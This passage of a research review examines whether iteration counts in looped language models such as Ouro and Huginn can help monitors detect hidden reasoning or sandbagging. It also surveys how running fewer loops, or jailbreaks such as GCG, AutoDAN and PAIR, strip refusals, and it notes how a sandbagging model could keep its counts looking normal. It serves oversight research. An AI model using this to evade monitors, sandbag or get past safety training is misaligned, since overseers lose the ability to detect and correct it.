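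Countermeasures nearly eliminate the effect. In 17 studies where researchers told participants how the test worked or how to beat it, the difference shrank to d = 0.128 and was not statistically significant. Nine of those studies used a format that may be easier to fake than the others, so the result may overstate how easy response times are to fake in general. People told only to lie convincingly still showed a large effect, which suggests that beating the test requires knowing how it works. A language model could well have learned how such a test works, because research on halting is public and may be in its training data.

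These findings make the third step plausible, but they don't justify expecting an effect of similar size in a looped model. Response time covers a whole act, from seeing the question to pressing the key, whereas realized steps cover only one token and can't exceed the cap. A model that sandbags over a long answer could spread the extra work across hundreds of tokens without using an unusual number of steps on any of them.

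### The count as a product of training and text

Research on halting supplies most of the case against reading counts as thought. The argument runs:

1. A halting head learns when to stop from next-token prediction, under a loss, a prior and a cap that the developer chose.
2. The same hidden states can produce different counts, depending on the exit rule and the batch.
3. When all these settings are fixed, most of the remaining variation reflects how hard the next token is to predict.
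4. A token can be hard to predict without any deliberation, and a token that serves a hidden aim can be easy to predict.
5. So the count says little about deliberation and nothing about motive.

Two examples illustrate the fourth premise. Hundreds of names could follow "The traveller's name was", but choosing one takes almost no reasoning. When a model deliberately fails a multiple-choice question, however, the wrong letter may be almost certain.

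Wu and colleagues provide the evidence for the second premise, and their results on Ouro's gate support the third. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) adds another reason for doubt. It compares eight models from four families, decoding each model's prediction after every iteration. In six of the eight, 76% to 89% of answer tokens already had their final leading candidate after the first iteration. Most of the later change in probabilities came after the choice was fixed, and the leading candidate's margin over the runner-up kept growing.

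Ouro's gate signalled a stop 3.2 to 4.1 iterations after the decision iteration, so most of the iterations in a high gate count may come after the model's choice has stopped changing. Part of that delay arose because the researchers ran Ouro for six iterations, although its developers had trained it for four. The delay could not have exceeded three iterations under a cap of four. The delay is also consistent with the good timing that Wu and colleagues found in Ouro's gate, because a model can become more confident in a word it already ranks first.

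The view that later iterations merely confirm an early choice fits Huginn less well. Only 33% of its answer tokens had settled after the first iteration, and it took eight to 11 of its 16 iterations to reach 90%. Anyone arguing for this view therefore needs to specify the model.

The first two premises are well supported, but they concern the level of the count. A gate with an arbitrary threshold might still respond differently to a test and to ordinary use, just as a badly calibrated thermometer can still show that one room is warmer than another. The conclusion about motive is too strong as worded, because an intention to fail could change the count if it makes the model waver between two answers. The argument does establish that a tester can't infer an intention from a high count, because too many innocent causes would produce the same number. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Olszowiec and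 colleagues tested for motive.

### The count as a pointer to other evidence

The modest position accepts those doubts and asks less of the count:

1. An iteration count, by any measure, has no meaning on its own.
2. If a tester holds the model, cap, exit rule, batch and task constant, none of them can explain a difference between two conditions.
3. Suppose the conditions differ only in whether the prompt looks like a test, and the count still changes by more than ordinary rewording would produce. The model is then processing the two prompts differently.
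4. The difference doesn't identify the cause.
5. It does tell the tester which prompts and tokens to examine with methods that might.

The second premise requires detailed records. Wu and colleagues recommend that developers of models with a halting head report the expected halting steps, the realized steps under a stated exit rule, and the iterations a batch runs. They also recommend stating how the system fills in the missing keys and values of tokens that stopped early. They want to prevent inflated efficiency claims, but a tester would need the same information to know that two conditions match.

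A commenter on the forum essay about Astra's architecture proposed a concrete version of this approach. After experimenting with Ouro-2.6B, the commenter reported that the output was identical after every iteration for more than 95% of tokens. The commenter suggested highlighting the remaining tokens for whoever monitors the chain of thought, since the extra depth made a difference there. The commenter also warned that seeing a change doesn't tell the monitor what caused it, and that many changes affect only the phrasing.

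The 95% is an informal figure, and the published ones are less favourable. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that Ouro's output after the third iteration matched its final output for 92% of tokens in Wikipedia text, so the last iteration alone changed about 8% of tokens. The 76% to 89% that Olszowiec and colleagues found is the closest equivalent to the commenter's figure. At their rates, a monitor would flag 110 to 240 tokens in a 1,000-token answer, compared with fewer than 50 at the commenter's rate. The type of text and the six iterations they ran on Ouro may each explain some of the gap.

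Flagging only late changes would shorten the list but might not make it more informative. *LoopCD* (2026) counted tokens that flipped late while Huginn solved arithmetic word problems. They made up 2.45% of positions in correct solutions and 2.96% in wrong ones. If correct and wrong solutions were equally common and equally long, about 55% of the flips would fall in the wrong ones, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. The wrong solutions were ordinary mistakes, not sandbagging, so late flips could still be more strongly linked to strategic behaviour. But a monitor would have to distinguish any strategic flips from the harmless ones that occur routinely.

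How useful a flag is therefore depends on the examination that follows it. Another commenter proposed logging the decoded state after each iteration and giving it to the monitor as side information. A commenter who had worked with Huginn thought such readouts could help, but expected them to be much less useful than a chain of thought because they show single candidate tokens instead of a connected line of reasoning.

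### Where the views part

The most basic disagreement is about whether harder problems in the same format take more iterations. If they don't, the hidden-thinking argument's first premise is false. Published accounts conflict. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* links harder tasks to later answers in Ouro, while Olszowiec and colleagues report that harder maths problems barely change how models settle. Sceptics could accept either result if the predictability of the next token explains it.

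A model could also take more iterations to settle on a harmful request for several reasons. The extra iterations might help determine whether it complies, the request might contain unusual words, or a refusal and a helpful reply might both be likely openings. To separate these explanations, a tester would need harmless prompts that have similar wording and leave the start of the reply equally uncertain.

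Even the direction of strategic behaviour's effect on the iteration count is in dispute. The comparison with humans suggests that a sandbagging model would run longer, because it has to work out an answer and then suppress it. But a model could also underperform by never attempting the problem, and it might then settle early. A tester who looks only for unusually high counts would miss this kind of sandbagging.

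The baseline matters to every view except the most sceptical. Anyone who says that a token took more iterations "than the visible task calls for" needs to know how many the task calls for. This is easier to measure in models than in people, because a tester can run the same model on thousands of paired prompts without it remembering the last one. But removing the signs of a test also changes the text, which can itself change the count.

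The last disagreement is over manipulation. A count that reveals hidden thinking in a model that has no information about the method might stop doing so once the model or its developer has a reason to make the counts look normal. Comparing matched conditions offers some protection against a crude change, such as lowering the exit threshold everywhere, because the change affects both conditions, but it doesn't protect against a model that has learned to produce the same count in both.

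## Whether harder problems take more iterations

The case for reading iterations as hidden thinking assumes that a looped model runs longer, or settles later, on harder input. The best-known support comes from Huginn. Geiping and colleagues plotted its benchmark scores against the number of iterations and found that it needed very few iterations to solve simple tasks such as SciQ, a set of science questions that mostly call for recall, and BLiMP, a grammar test. Its scores on GSM8K's word problems and HumanEval's programming exercises rose only with many more iterations.

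### Differences between tasks

Huginn took more iterations to improve on MMLU than on SciQ, both of which are multiple-choice benchmarks. On SciQ, it scored 47.1% with one iteration, 80.0% with four and 92.1% with eight, and gained little after that. On MMLU, it scored 25.3% with eight iterations, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and 31.3% with 16.

The team also trained an ordinary model with the same number of parameters on the same data, up to 180 billion tokens. At that stage, Huginn scored 80.6% on SciQ and the ordinary model scored 73.2%. The gap was proportionally larger on GSM8K, where Huginn scored 9% to 10% and the ordinary model about 2%. The gains from further training depended on running more iterations. Between 180 billion and 800 billion tokens, Huginn's score on ARC-Easy rose by 16 percentage points with 32 iterations and by less than one point with a single iteration.

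Extra iterations therefore improve scores, and they help more on some tasks than on others. But all these runs used fixed iteration counts, so the scores show how much a task benefits from extra iterations, not whether the model runs more of them when a task is hard. To test that, a tester would look at how many iterations each token runs before it stops. Geiping and colleagues applied their KL exit rule to MMLU subjects and found that Huginn converged sooner on high-school mathematics than on logical fallacies or moral scenarios, an order few people would have predicted from the subjects' difficulty.

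Differences in iteration counts between tasks can reflect format as well as difficulty. *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (Luo and Yu, 2026) explains that the standard evaluation scores a single answer token on MMLU but the text of each option on ARC. Matching an answer to its letter is a small separate task, and Huginn is bad at it. On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science questions, Huginn got 27 of 128 questions right (21%) when Luo and Yu scored the letters. When they scored the full text of the options, it averaged 49% on a different set of 32 questions. The samples are small, but the difference is large enough to suggest that some of the iterations MMLU seems to require go into picking the right letter.

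Iteration counts also depend on the kind of token being predicted. Logan (2026), in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, trained a looped model with 57 million parameters on educational web text and measured when each token's prediction stopped changing. Half the tokens had converged by the sixth iteration, while about a tenth were still changing at the eighth. Whitespace converged earliest and content words latest. If larger models behave the same way, a dense paragraph will take more iterations per token than heavily indented code, regardless of which is harder to understand. Logan tested only one small model with a single random seed, so the ordering may not hold elsewhere, but the result is enough to make comparisons of raw iteration counts between subjects unreliable.

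### Harder problems in the same format

Olszowiec and colleagues avoided these problems by grading difficulty within a single type of task. They tested eight models: four versions of Ouro (two sizes, each with and without reasoning training), Huginn, Rec-OLMo, Parcae and LoopUS. The developers of LoopUS made it by converting an ordinary Qwen model into a looped one with a halting head. The models answered 270 problems from MATH, a set of mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty, and 300 sums using numbers of one to three digits.

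The team counted how often the leading candidate changed from one iteration to the next. They also recorded whether the hidden state had settled, meaning that the last third of the steps between successive states were on average less than a quarter as long as the first third.

Between the easiest and hardest MATH problems, the number of times the leading candidate changed per token differed by less than 0.08 in every model, and the share of settled tokens differed by less than three percentage points. Olszowiec and colleagues conclude that none of the models visibly works harder on harder problems. The 0.08 bound is stronger evidence for models whose leading candidate changes more often. Huginn's changed 1.35 times per token on MATH, so a shift of 0.08 would be about 6%. The larger reasoning-trained Ouro model averaged only 0.24 changes, so the same shift would be a third of that.

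Most of the models decide too early for difficulty to make much difference. The four Ouro models, Parcae and Rec-OLMo decide most answer tokens at the first iteration, so a hard problem could only affect the rest. LoopUS had decided 96% of its tokens by the second iteration. Huginn decides gradually, and it was the only model to show a clear effect of difficulty. Its leading candidate changed about 1.3 times per token on one-digit sums and 1.7 times on three-digit sums.

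The same data show that comparisons between tasks can be misleading. In six of the eight models, including Huginn and all four versions of Ouro, the leading candidate changed more often per token on the sums than on MATH, even though a sum such as "What is 17 + 25?" is easier. This is probably because much of a written solution consists of connecting words and repeated symbols, which are easy to predict, whereas digits make up much of the answer to a sum.

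This dilution also weakens the finding that difficulty has no effect. In a hard MATH problem, three or four tokens at the difficult points might take far more iterations than usual, and an average over hundreds of tokens would hide them. A model can also respond to a hard problem by writing a longer solution with the same number of iterations per token. The study therefore rules out only a general rise in iterations per token.

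Other limits come from how the team ran the models. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so the decision iteration always marked when the model settled on the word it wrote. With random sampling, the model might write a word that had never been the most likely at any iteration. They also ran Huginn for 16 iterations, although its training averaged 32. No model stopped early, so the study has no realized steps to compare across difficulty levels. The closest substitute is the iteration at which the output of Ouro's gate peaked. Between the easiest and hardest problems, it moved from 3.15 to 3.23 (counting from zero) in the smaller base model and stayed flat in the other three.

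The long delay between a decision and the firing of Ouro's gate overstates how long a token would run in use. Olszowiec and colleagues counted the gate as firing at the first iteration from which its raw output stayed above 0.5. By that definition it fired at iteration 4.7 to 5.9 on average, beyond Ouro's trained depth of four. Ouro's cumulative exit rule with a 50% threshold can never stop later than that iteration and will often stop sooner.

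In the Ouro models, 63% to 66% of prompt tokens had their final leading candidate after one iteration, compared with 76% to 89% of answer tokens, presumably because a model can predict its own text more easily than someone else's. A tester who pools prompt and answer tokens will therefore get a higher iteration count from a long prompt with a short answer than from a short prompt with a long answer, even if the two problems are equally hard.

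### Tasks with a known amount of work

MATH levels are human ratings of difficulty, and a problem that people find hard may not require more computation from a model. In *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers*, Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026) chose tasks whose required computation they could work out in advance. They trained two versions of small looped models. One assigns each token a number of iterations before the loop begins, and the other decides after each iteration whether to continue. Training rewarded correct predictions and discouraged long runs, but it included no labels for which inputs were difficult.

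In one task, the models evaluated arithmetic expressions with 3 to 16 operations. In another, they had to list everything that a given node depends on in a graph of 3 to 30 nodes. Both versions ran more iterations as the expressions and graphs grew. The team also used an artificial language with a known grammar, in which some words leave more possible sentence structures open than others. The expected number of iterations rose with that ambiguity, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for the version that decides in advance and 0.46 for the one that decides as it goes.

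Moosa and colleagues trained models on 23 standard algorithmic problems, such as sorting, with only some input sizes in the training data. The models learned without labels to run longer on larger inputs, which is the best evidence that iteration counts can follow the amount of work a task requires. But their accuracy fell sharply at sizes they had not seen, including sizes between those in the training data, so a higher count didn't mean that the model was carrying out the right procedure. A tester could have inferred from the count alone that the input was large, but not that the model was successfully sorting it.

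On the graph task, the version that decided in advance mostly gave more iterations to nodes with many connections, a feature it could read directly from the input. A tester who uses these counts is therefore largely measuring the layout of the question. The other version's counts depended much more on the state of the search, such as how deep it had gone and how many nodes were waiting. Both versions solved the task about equally well.

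In the arithmetic task, the version that sets its iteration count in advance used extra iterations on operators in the question that came just after a completed sub-expression, and more when that sub-expression was larger. This is consistent with the model computing intermediate values while processing the question, before it began to answer.

The pattern did not hold for problems in ordinary language. Moosa and colleagues added the same deciders to a looped version of Llama, capped at eight iterations, and trained it on about five billion tokens of mathematical text. They tested it on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school word problems with two harder versions, one that adds a clause to each question and one that adds two.

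| Questions | Accuracy, decides in advance | Mean iterations | Accuracy, decides as it goes | Mean iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.7% | 6.060 | 43.7% | 4.108 |
| One extra clause | 24.1% | 6.004 | 23.0% | 4.105 |
| Two extra clauses | 5.8% | 5.982 | 5.1% | 4.001 |

Accuracy fell by almost nine tenths while the iteration count fell slightly. The count is again an average over all answer tokens, so it could hide a few long runs. The model also got about 19 in 20 of the hardest questions wrong, and more iterations may not help a model that has no way of solving a problem. Moosa and colleagues conclude that the allocation of iterations is not easy to interpret on natural language.

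The training curves show that the small models ran close to the maximum number of iterations on most inputs early in training, and later used fewer while keeping their accuracy. Two checkpoints of the same model could therefore give very different counts on the same problem, even if both solved it.

### Late changes and correct answers

In some looped models, the decision iteration comes late for many tokens. Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, trained RecursiveGPT-Large, a 404-million-parameter model, on 100 million words. It runs 24 iterations for every token and has no halting head. They measured the decision iteration, which they call the settle depth, for 65,536 tokens. About half had settled by the sixteenth iteration, but 10.8% settled at the twenty-third and 19.1% at the twenty-fourth.

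Those late decisions are weak evidence of difficulty. Another 13.5% of tokens settled at exactly the fourteenth iteration, and it is hard to see why so many would need precisely 14. Each iteration uses the same main weights but has its own normalization settings and biases, so a simpler explanation is that some iterations change more predictions than others. Gülbahar and colleagues took the tokens from documents in the training data and did not compare easy text with hard text. A fifth of the tokens changed at the last iteration available, so the cap probably cut off some later changes.

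If late iterations do useful reasoning, they should also correct wrong answers more often than they make right answers wrong. Luo and Yu tested this in Huginn by comparing its answers after a given iteration with its answers after 32 iterations, using 128 questions from each of two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Compared from iteration | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong | Change in accuracy (points) |
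|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 24 | 7 | 30 | +13.3 |
| MMLU | 8 | 18 | 12 | 26 | +4.7 |
| MMLU | 16 | 4 | 6 | 10 | −1.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 23 | 27 | 51 | −3.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 8 | 21 | 12 | 44 | +7.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 16 | 9 | 10 | 10 | −0.8 |

Of the rows shown, only the gain from the fourth iteration on MMLU is clearly different from zero. After the sixteenth iteration, 20 MMLU answers changed, and only four of them became correct. The most common late change overall was from one wrong answer to another. The model's wavering between options seldom led to the right answer, though an observer might call it deliberation.

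The changes also switched Huginn's leading answer more often than their size alone would predict. Luo and Yu shuffled each question's change in scores among the four options in every possible way and measured how often the leading answer stayed the same. On ARC-Challenge, the real changes preserved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 76.5% for the shuffled ones. On MMLU, the figures were 78.1% and 82.3%. On ARC-Challenge, though, about half of the excess switches were between wrong answers, and the rest were split almost evenly between corrections and new mistakes. Huginn's final accuracy in this format was only 34% on MMLU and 21% on ARC-Challenge, so a more capable model might benefit more from its late changes.

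Extra iterations can also make predictions worse. Olszowiec and colleagues measured this on prompt tokens, where they knew the true next token. The smaller base Ouro model predicted 60.5% of tokens correctly at its best iteration and 58.0% at the sixth. Both base models did best at the third or fourth iteration, which is no deeper than they were trained to run. The reasoning-trained versions usually did best after one or two iterations. By the sixth, the larger one's predictions had gone from right to wrong on 6.3% of tokens and from wrong to right on only 3.9%. Reasoning training doesn't teach a model to predict prompts written by other people, so this decline doesn't necessarily mean that the model's solutions also get worse.

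Huginn showed no such decline. Its accuracy on prompt tokens rose from 45.4% to 62.0%, with nearly all of the gain in the first eight to ten iterations. A control experiment by Logan suggests that training is one reason for the difference. On simple stories, a model always trained with four iterations had a loss of 1.97 at four iterations and 2.50 at 16. A model of the same size trained with random iteration counts had a loss of 1.88 at both eight and 16. Neither model predicted better when run past its usual depth.

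### What the intermediate states contain

Decoding the intermediate states is a more direct way to test whether iterations are steps of reasoning. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, gave Huginn arithmetic problems with three one-digit numbers, such as 2 × 3 + 1, and told it to return only the answer. If the model works step by step, the intermediate result 6 should rise towards the top of its predictions first, and the final answer 7 should follow some iterations later.

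Lu and colleagues found no such sequence. In 67 problems that Huginn answered correctly, the intermediate result and the final answer both rose quickly in the first few iterations, and the final answer generally ranked higher. Around the sixth iteration, the two briefly swapped places in most examples. Lu and colleagues say this might indicate that the model was re-evaluating the answer in light of the intermediate result, but they left the question for later work.

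The method can miss hidden reasoning. Lu and colleagues decoded the states either by applying the output head directly or by first running Huginn's two exit layers, and the results could differ completely. For the same state after the last layer of the block, applying the head directly produced words like "friendships" and "impulse", while running the exit layers first produced digits. The model may also store an intermediate result in a form that neither approach can decode. Huginn also answered only 19% of the sums correctly, so it is a poor model in which to look for hidden reasoning. Lu and colleagues say that their results don't rule out such reasoning.

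Their second experiment may be more informative for testers. They ran Huginn on GSM8K without letting it write out its reasoning. It scored 3.1% with four iterations and 4.9% with 32, and it did no better with 256. When it could write, it scored 24.9% or 38.1%, depending on how strictly the answers had to match. Geiping and colleagues' large gains on GSM8K came from a format that allowed written reasoning. These results suggest that Huginn's iterations mostly help it write each step well and cannot replace the writing. A model of this size seems unlikely to do a long calculation that leaves no trace in the text. The results are weak evidence about much larger models, which can do more in a single pass.

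Later studies have mixed findings on what each iteration does. Olszowiec and colleagues tracked the models' attention when the prompt stated the answer to a question. At the first iteration, no model gave the answer more attention than an even spread would. The smaller base Ouro model then increased its attention to the answer sixteenfold within two iterations, and Huginn reached a similar level more slowly. So later iterations do fetch relevant information in these two models. Parcae and Rec-OLMo never gave the answer special attention.

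In all eight models, the attention heads, the parts of a layer that each look up information in their own way, kept their roles from one iteration to the next. If the iterations were distinct stages of an argument, one might expect the same head to do different jobs at different stages. Olszowiec and colleagues also cite Blayney and colleagues, who found that looped models repeat similar stages of processing in every iteration. Both findings fit better with a model that goes over the same problem several times than with one that completes step one in the first iteration and step two in the second.

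### Why a late stop need not mean planning

When the count does vary, much of the variation comes from how close the candidates' scores are and how those scores change. Suppose one candidate leads after some iteration. Following Luo and Yu, let g(b) be its lead over a competitor b at that point, and let u(b) be how much b gains on the leader before the last iteration. The leader stays ahead if u(b) < g(b) for every competitor b.

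For example, the leader may be 2 points ahead of B and 5 points ahead of C. If B then gains 1 point and C gains 4, the leader still wins, even though C has gained more than the leader's smallest margin. The answer also stays the same when all the scores rise together or the leader pulls further ahead. A rule that halts the model only once the scores stop moving would keep it running through all of these changes.

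Luo and Yu's results show that a count based on movement in the scores can be nearly twice as high as one based on the answer. They applied a cautious test to Huginn's MMLU answers, treating an answer as safe only when its lead was more than twice the largest later change in any option's score. On average, answers passed this test at about iteration 22 of 32, but the leading option already matched the final answer at about iteration 12. Both figures come from checks at every eighth iteration, and both require a completed run, so an operator couldn't use them to stop a model early.

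A token can also have a late decision iteration when the model has not searched for anything. If "big" and "large" have nearly equal scores, a tiny late change can swap which one scores higher.

The typical count also depends on how many iterations the developer used in training. Logan's model trained with an average of four iterations stopped improving at about four, and his model trained with an average of eight stopped improving at about eight. Based on these two models and a consistency check against Huginn, he proposes that models generally finish at around their usual training depth. If he is right, a token that settles at the eighth iteration could be ordinary in one model and extreme in another.

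To show that late iterations carry out a search or a plan, researchers would have to identify an intermediate result in the hidden state, change it, and see whether the answer changes to match. Lu and colleagues suggest one such technique, activation patching, which copies part of the internal state from one run into another, but they did not try it on Huginn.

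## Whether harmful requests change when a model stops

The closest published test of iteration counts on safety-relevant text compares harmful requests with harmless ones. A model with safety training has to treat the two differently, so if weighing a request takes extra iterations, the extra iterations should show up in this comparison. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, looked for a difference in Ouro and found almost none.

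### Exit counts on the two kinds of request

The team used 260 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from three public collections. JailbreakBench supplied 100 of each, matched by topic. AdvBench supplied another 100 harmful prompts, and XSTest supplied 60 harmful and 100 harmless ones.

The study covers Huginn and the four Ouro models, whose reasoning-trained versions are called Thinking. It reports exit counts for three of the Ouro models under the cumulative exit rule.

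| Model | Threshold | Mean exit, harmful | Mean exit, harmless | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.1 | 1.86 | 1.83 | +0.028 |
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.25 | 2.43 | 2.37 | +0.058 |
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.99 | +0.016 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 0.1 | 2.44 | 2.40 | +0.042 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 0.25 | 2.78 | 2.75 | +0.032 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 0.5 | 3.45 | 3.45 | −0.003 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 0.1 | 2.02 | 2.03 | −0.011 |
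| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 0.25 | 2.55 | 2.54 | +0.016 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 0.5 | 3.14 | 3.17 | −0.026 |

The largest difference is 0.058 iterations, and three of the nine differences are negative. At a threshold of 1.0, every token runs all four iterations, so the difference is zero. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these differences, but even if the largest is real, it is far too small to help a tester classify a single prompt.

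Average exit counts may vary little with content. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) recorded the iteration at which tokens stopped in Ouro and Huginn on three ordinary workloads, Alpaca, ShareGPT and ArXiv. At a given threshold, the distributions differed only modestly across the three. Harmfulness also played no part in training Ouro's gate.

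As with the maths problems, Azizi and colleagues' averages could hide a few long runs. If one token in fifty ran four iterations instead of two, the mean would rise by only 0.04, which is within the range of differences in the table. Early stops could also offset a few long runs at the point where the model settles on refusing, because refusals tend to use stock phrases, which are easy to predict and so should stop early.

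### What the later iterations change

The later iterations may still have an effect even when the counts are equal. Azizi and colleagues also ran the models at fixed depths, with the same weights and prompts, and had a second language model judge whether each answer was a refusal or gave real help.

Shallow runs often produce broken text, which a judge may count as harmful help even though nobody could use it. The team therefore dropped an answer if more than 25% of its three-word sequences repeated earlier ones, or if more than 2% of its neighbouring word pairs were the same word twice. The table shows the results for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking. The GSM8K scores come from 120 problems and don't use the filter.

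| Iterations | Harmful-prompt answers kept | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts helped | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% | 62.2% | 30.8% |
| 2 | 99.2% | 70.5% | 6.2% | 20.5% | 69.2% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 85.7% | 7.2% | 5.4% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.3% | 4.6% | 3.8% | 77.5% |

With two iterations instead of four, the model keeps 89% of its maths score but helps with harmful requests more than five times as often. The filter barely affects this comparison because it removes less than 1% of the answers at two iterations. A larger judge from the same family gave lower rates, 16.3% with two iterations and 2.7% with four, but about the same ratio. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking is less affected by the reduction from four iterations to two. Its rate of harmful help rose only from 3.5% to 5.4%, though it reached 34.4% with a single iteration.

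Harmful and harmless prompts can largely be told apart from Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's hidden state after one iteration. Azizi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hidden state after each iteration to separate the two kinds of prompt. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.967 after one iteration and 0.986 after four. One iteration of this model already runs through 24 layers, so the high early score is not very surprising.

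Azizi and colleagues conclude that the later iterations turn this recognition into a refusal. The AUC alone doesn't establish this, because a classifier can pick up information that the model never uses. But they also found that altering the internal state along a direction associated with refusal changed how often the models refused.

Another check needed no judge because it involved no generated text. The team compared the probabilities the model gave to a sentence that begins to comply and to a refusal. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking gave the complying sentence the higher probability on 40.5% of harmful prompts with four iterations and 77.0% with one. On harmless prompts, the figure hardly changed, from 76.0% to 78.0%. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking showed no such effect, so the evidence for that model comes from the judged answers.

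It is less clear that looping itself is responsible. When Azizi and colleagues removed two of the 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B, which does not loop, the model lost more of its maths ability than of its ability to refuse selectively. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, run for one iteration, lost more of its ability to refuse selectively. The other two Ouro models' results were in the same direction as Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's, but the difference was not statistically clear.

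But ordinary models can also stop refusing some harmful requests when they skip computation. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) tested versions of Llama that skip some layers for some tokens. On WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial requests, the full model gave harmful responses 8.3% of the time, compared with 41.7% and 31.3% for two layer-skipping versions. As in Ouro, harmful intent was detectable in earlier layers, but running or skipping a single later layer could change whether the answer was safe.

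Li and Harris found no simple relation between safety and the amount of computation. Restoring a single skipped layer made responses safer or less safe, depending on the layer. They then trained a router, the component that chooses which layers to run, on feedback about whether complete answers were safe. Compared with one of the earlier layer-skipping models, the model with this router gave fewer unsafe responses on WildJailbreak (30.2% rather than 41.7%) and used 24.5% less computation. A tester who assumed that careful handling of a request takes more computation would have mistaken this reduction for a sign of less careful handling.

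Extra iterations can therefore change whether a model helps or refuses, even though the exit rule doesn't run more of them on the requests where they make that difference. This supports the hidden-thinking view's claim that late iterations can affect behaviour, but not its assumption that the iteration count rises when they do.

### A complication in Ouro-1.4B

Azizi and colleagues list the exit rule among the repairs that do not work because it doesn't give harmful requests more iterations, but their figures for Ouro-1.4B are more favorable to it. They measure selective refusal by the refusal gap, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones. A model scores zero if it refuses everything or refuses nothing.

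With all four iterations, Ouro-1.4B had a refusal gap of 0.712 before filtering. With a threshold of 0.1, it averaged fewer than two iterations and still had a gap of 0.703. Fixing the depth at two iterations used slightly more computation but gave a gap of only 0.534. Broken text explains little of this shortfall, because the fixed-depth gap was still only 0.565 after filtering.

In this model, the gate seems to give extra iterations to tokens that matter for refusing, even though the average is the same for both kinds of prompt. Perhaps it runs longer on the opening words of every reply. If so, harmless and harmful requests would get the same extra iterations, and the count would show where the model selects its response but not which response it selects. The gate's advantage over fixed depths with the same average computation nearly vanished in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking (0.721 against 0.697)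 and reversed in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking (0.761 against 0.797).

A simulation by Azizi and colleagues supports the same conclusion. For each prompt, they picked the shallowest depth at which Ouro-1.4B had behaved correctly. This gave a refusal gap of 0.896 at an average of 1.52 iterations, better than the model at full depth. Choosing the best of four recorded outcomes inflates this result, since some of the successes will be luck. When they instead chose one depth for all harmful prompts and another for all harmless ones, the gap was close to the one from using a single depth for all prompts. Prompts differ in how many iterations they need for a correct response, but whether a prompt is harmful does little to predict that number.

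### Safety at other depths and under attack

Earlier evidence suggested that more iterations make Ouro safer. Zhu and colleagues tested it on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 requests in 11 prohibited categories, and found that its answers became less harmful as iterations increased from one to eight. The improvement continued past the trained depth of four iterations, where scores on ordinary benchmarks were already falling.

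They also plotted the hidden states for 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions and saw the two groups move apart over successive iterations. This finding and the classifier's success after the first iteration can both be true, because the plot shows only the directions in which the states vary most, whereas a classifier can use any direction that separates the groups.

In *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the trend holds under jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past safety training. They used four sets of harmful requests and three automated attacks. GCG appends an optimised string of characters, AutoDAN evolves readable prompts, and PAIR has another language model rewrite the request. They built each attack against Ouro at each depth from one to four, then ran it at all four depths, which gave 192 combinations per model.

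The table gives the percentage of answers that a classifier judged harmful. DPO is a standard method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. SafeBridge is the team's own method.

| Model | Prompts | 1 iteration | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, as released | Plain | 25.9 | 39.3 | 26.9 | 24.4 |
| 1.4B, as released | Attacks | 29.9 | 48.9 | 61.8 | 61.1 |
| 1.4B, DPO | Plain | 33.9 | 6.3 | 4.1 | 26.5 |
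| 1.4B, DPO | Attacks | 19.2 | 2.7 | 26.9 | 35.4 |
| 1.4B, SafeBridge | Attacks | 12.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| 2.6B, as released | Plain | 41.1 | 21.7 | 29.6 | 28.3 |
| 2.6B, as released | Attacks | 48.1 | 70.2 | 72.9 | 71.5 |
| 2.6B, DPO | Attacks | 33.5 | 47.0 | 61.6 | 37.6 |
| 2.6B, SafeBridge | Attacks | 14.1 | 7.7 | 9.4 | 8.3 |

The released models were somewhat safer on plain requests at four iterations than at one, though safety did not improve steadily in between. Under attack, they were much less safe at three or four iterations than at one.

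Azizi and colleagues tried three simple jailbreak templates on the Thinking models and found nearly the opposite, with the highest rates of harmful help at a single iteration. The two studies used different attacks and models, and they also handled gibberish differently. Wang and colleagues counted every answer, so gibberish lowers their success rate, while Azizi and colleagues removed it before calculating theirs. Part of the rise with depth in Wang and colleagues' results may therefore come from the model writing more coherently, rather than from it becoming more likely to comply.

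The classifier's verdicts also need careful interpretation. In one published example, the larger DPO model at four iterations outlined how it would steal hospital records, labeled the outline unsafe, and declined to answer. The classifier counted this as a successful attack. The response did include the outline, but a tester interested in the model's final decision would count it as a refusal.

### What a result at one depth is worth

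Both studies imply that a safety result describes a model only at the depth tested. Full depth is not always the worst case. The larger DPO model was most vulnerable at three iterations, so a tester who ran only the usual four would have reported 37.6% and missed the 61.6% at three.

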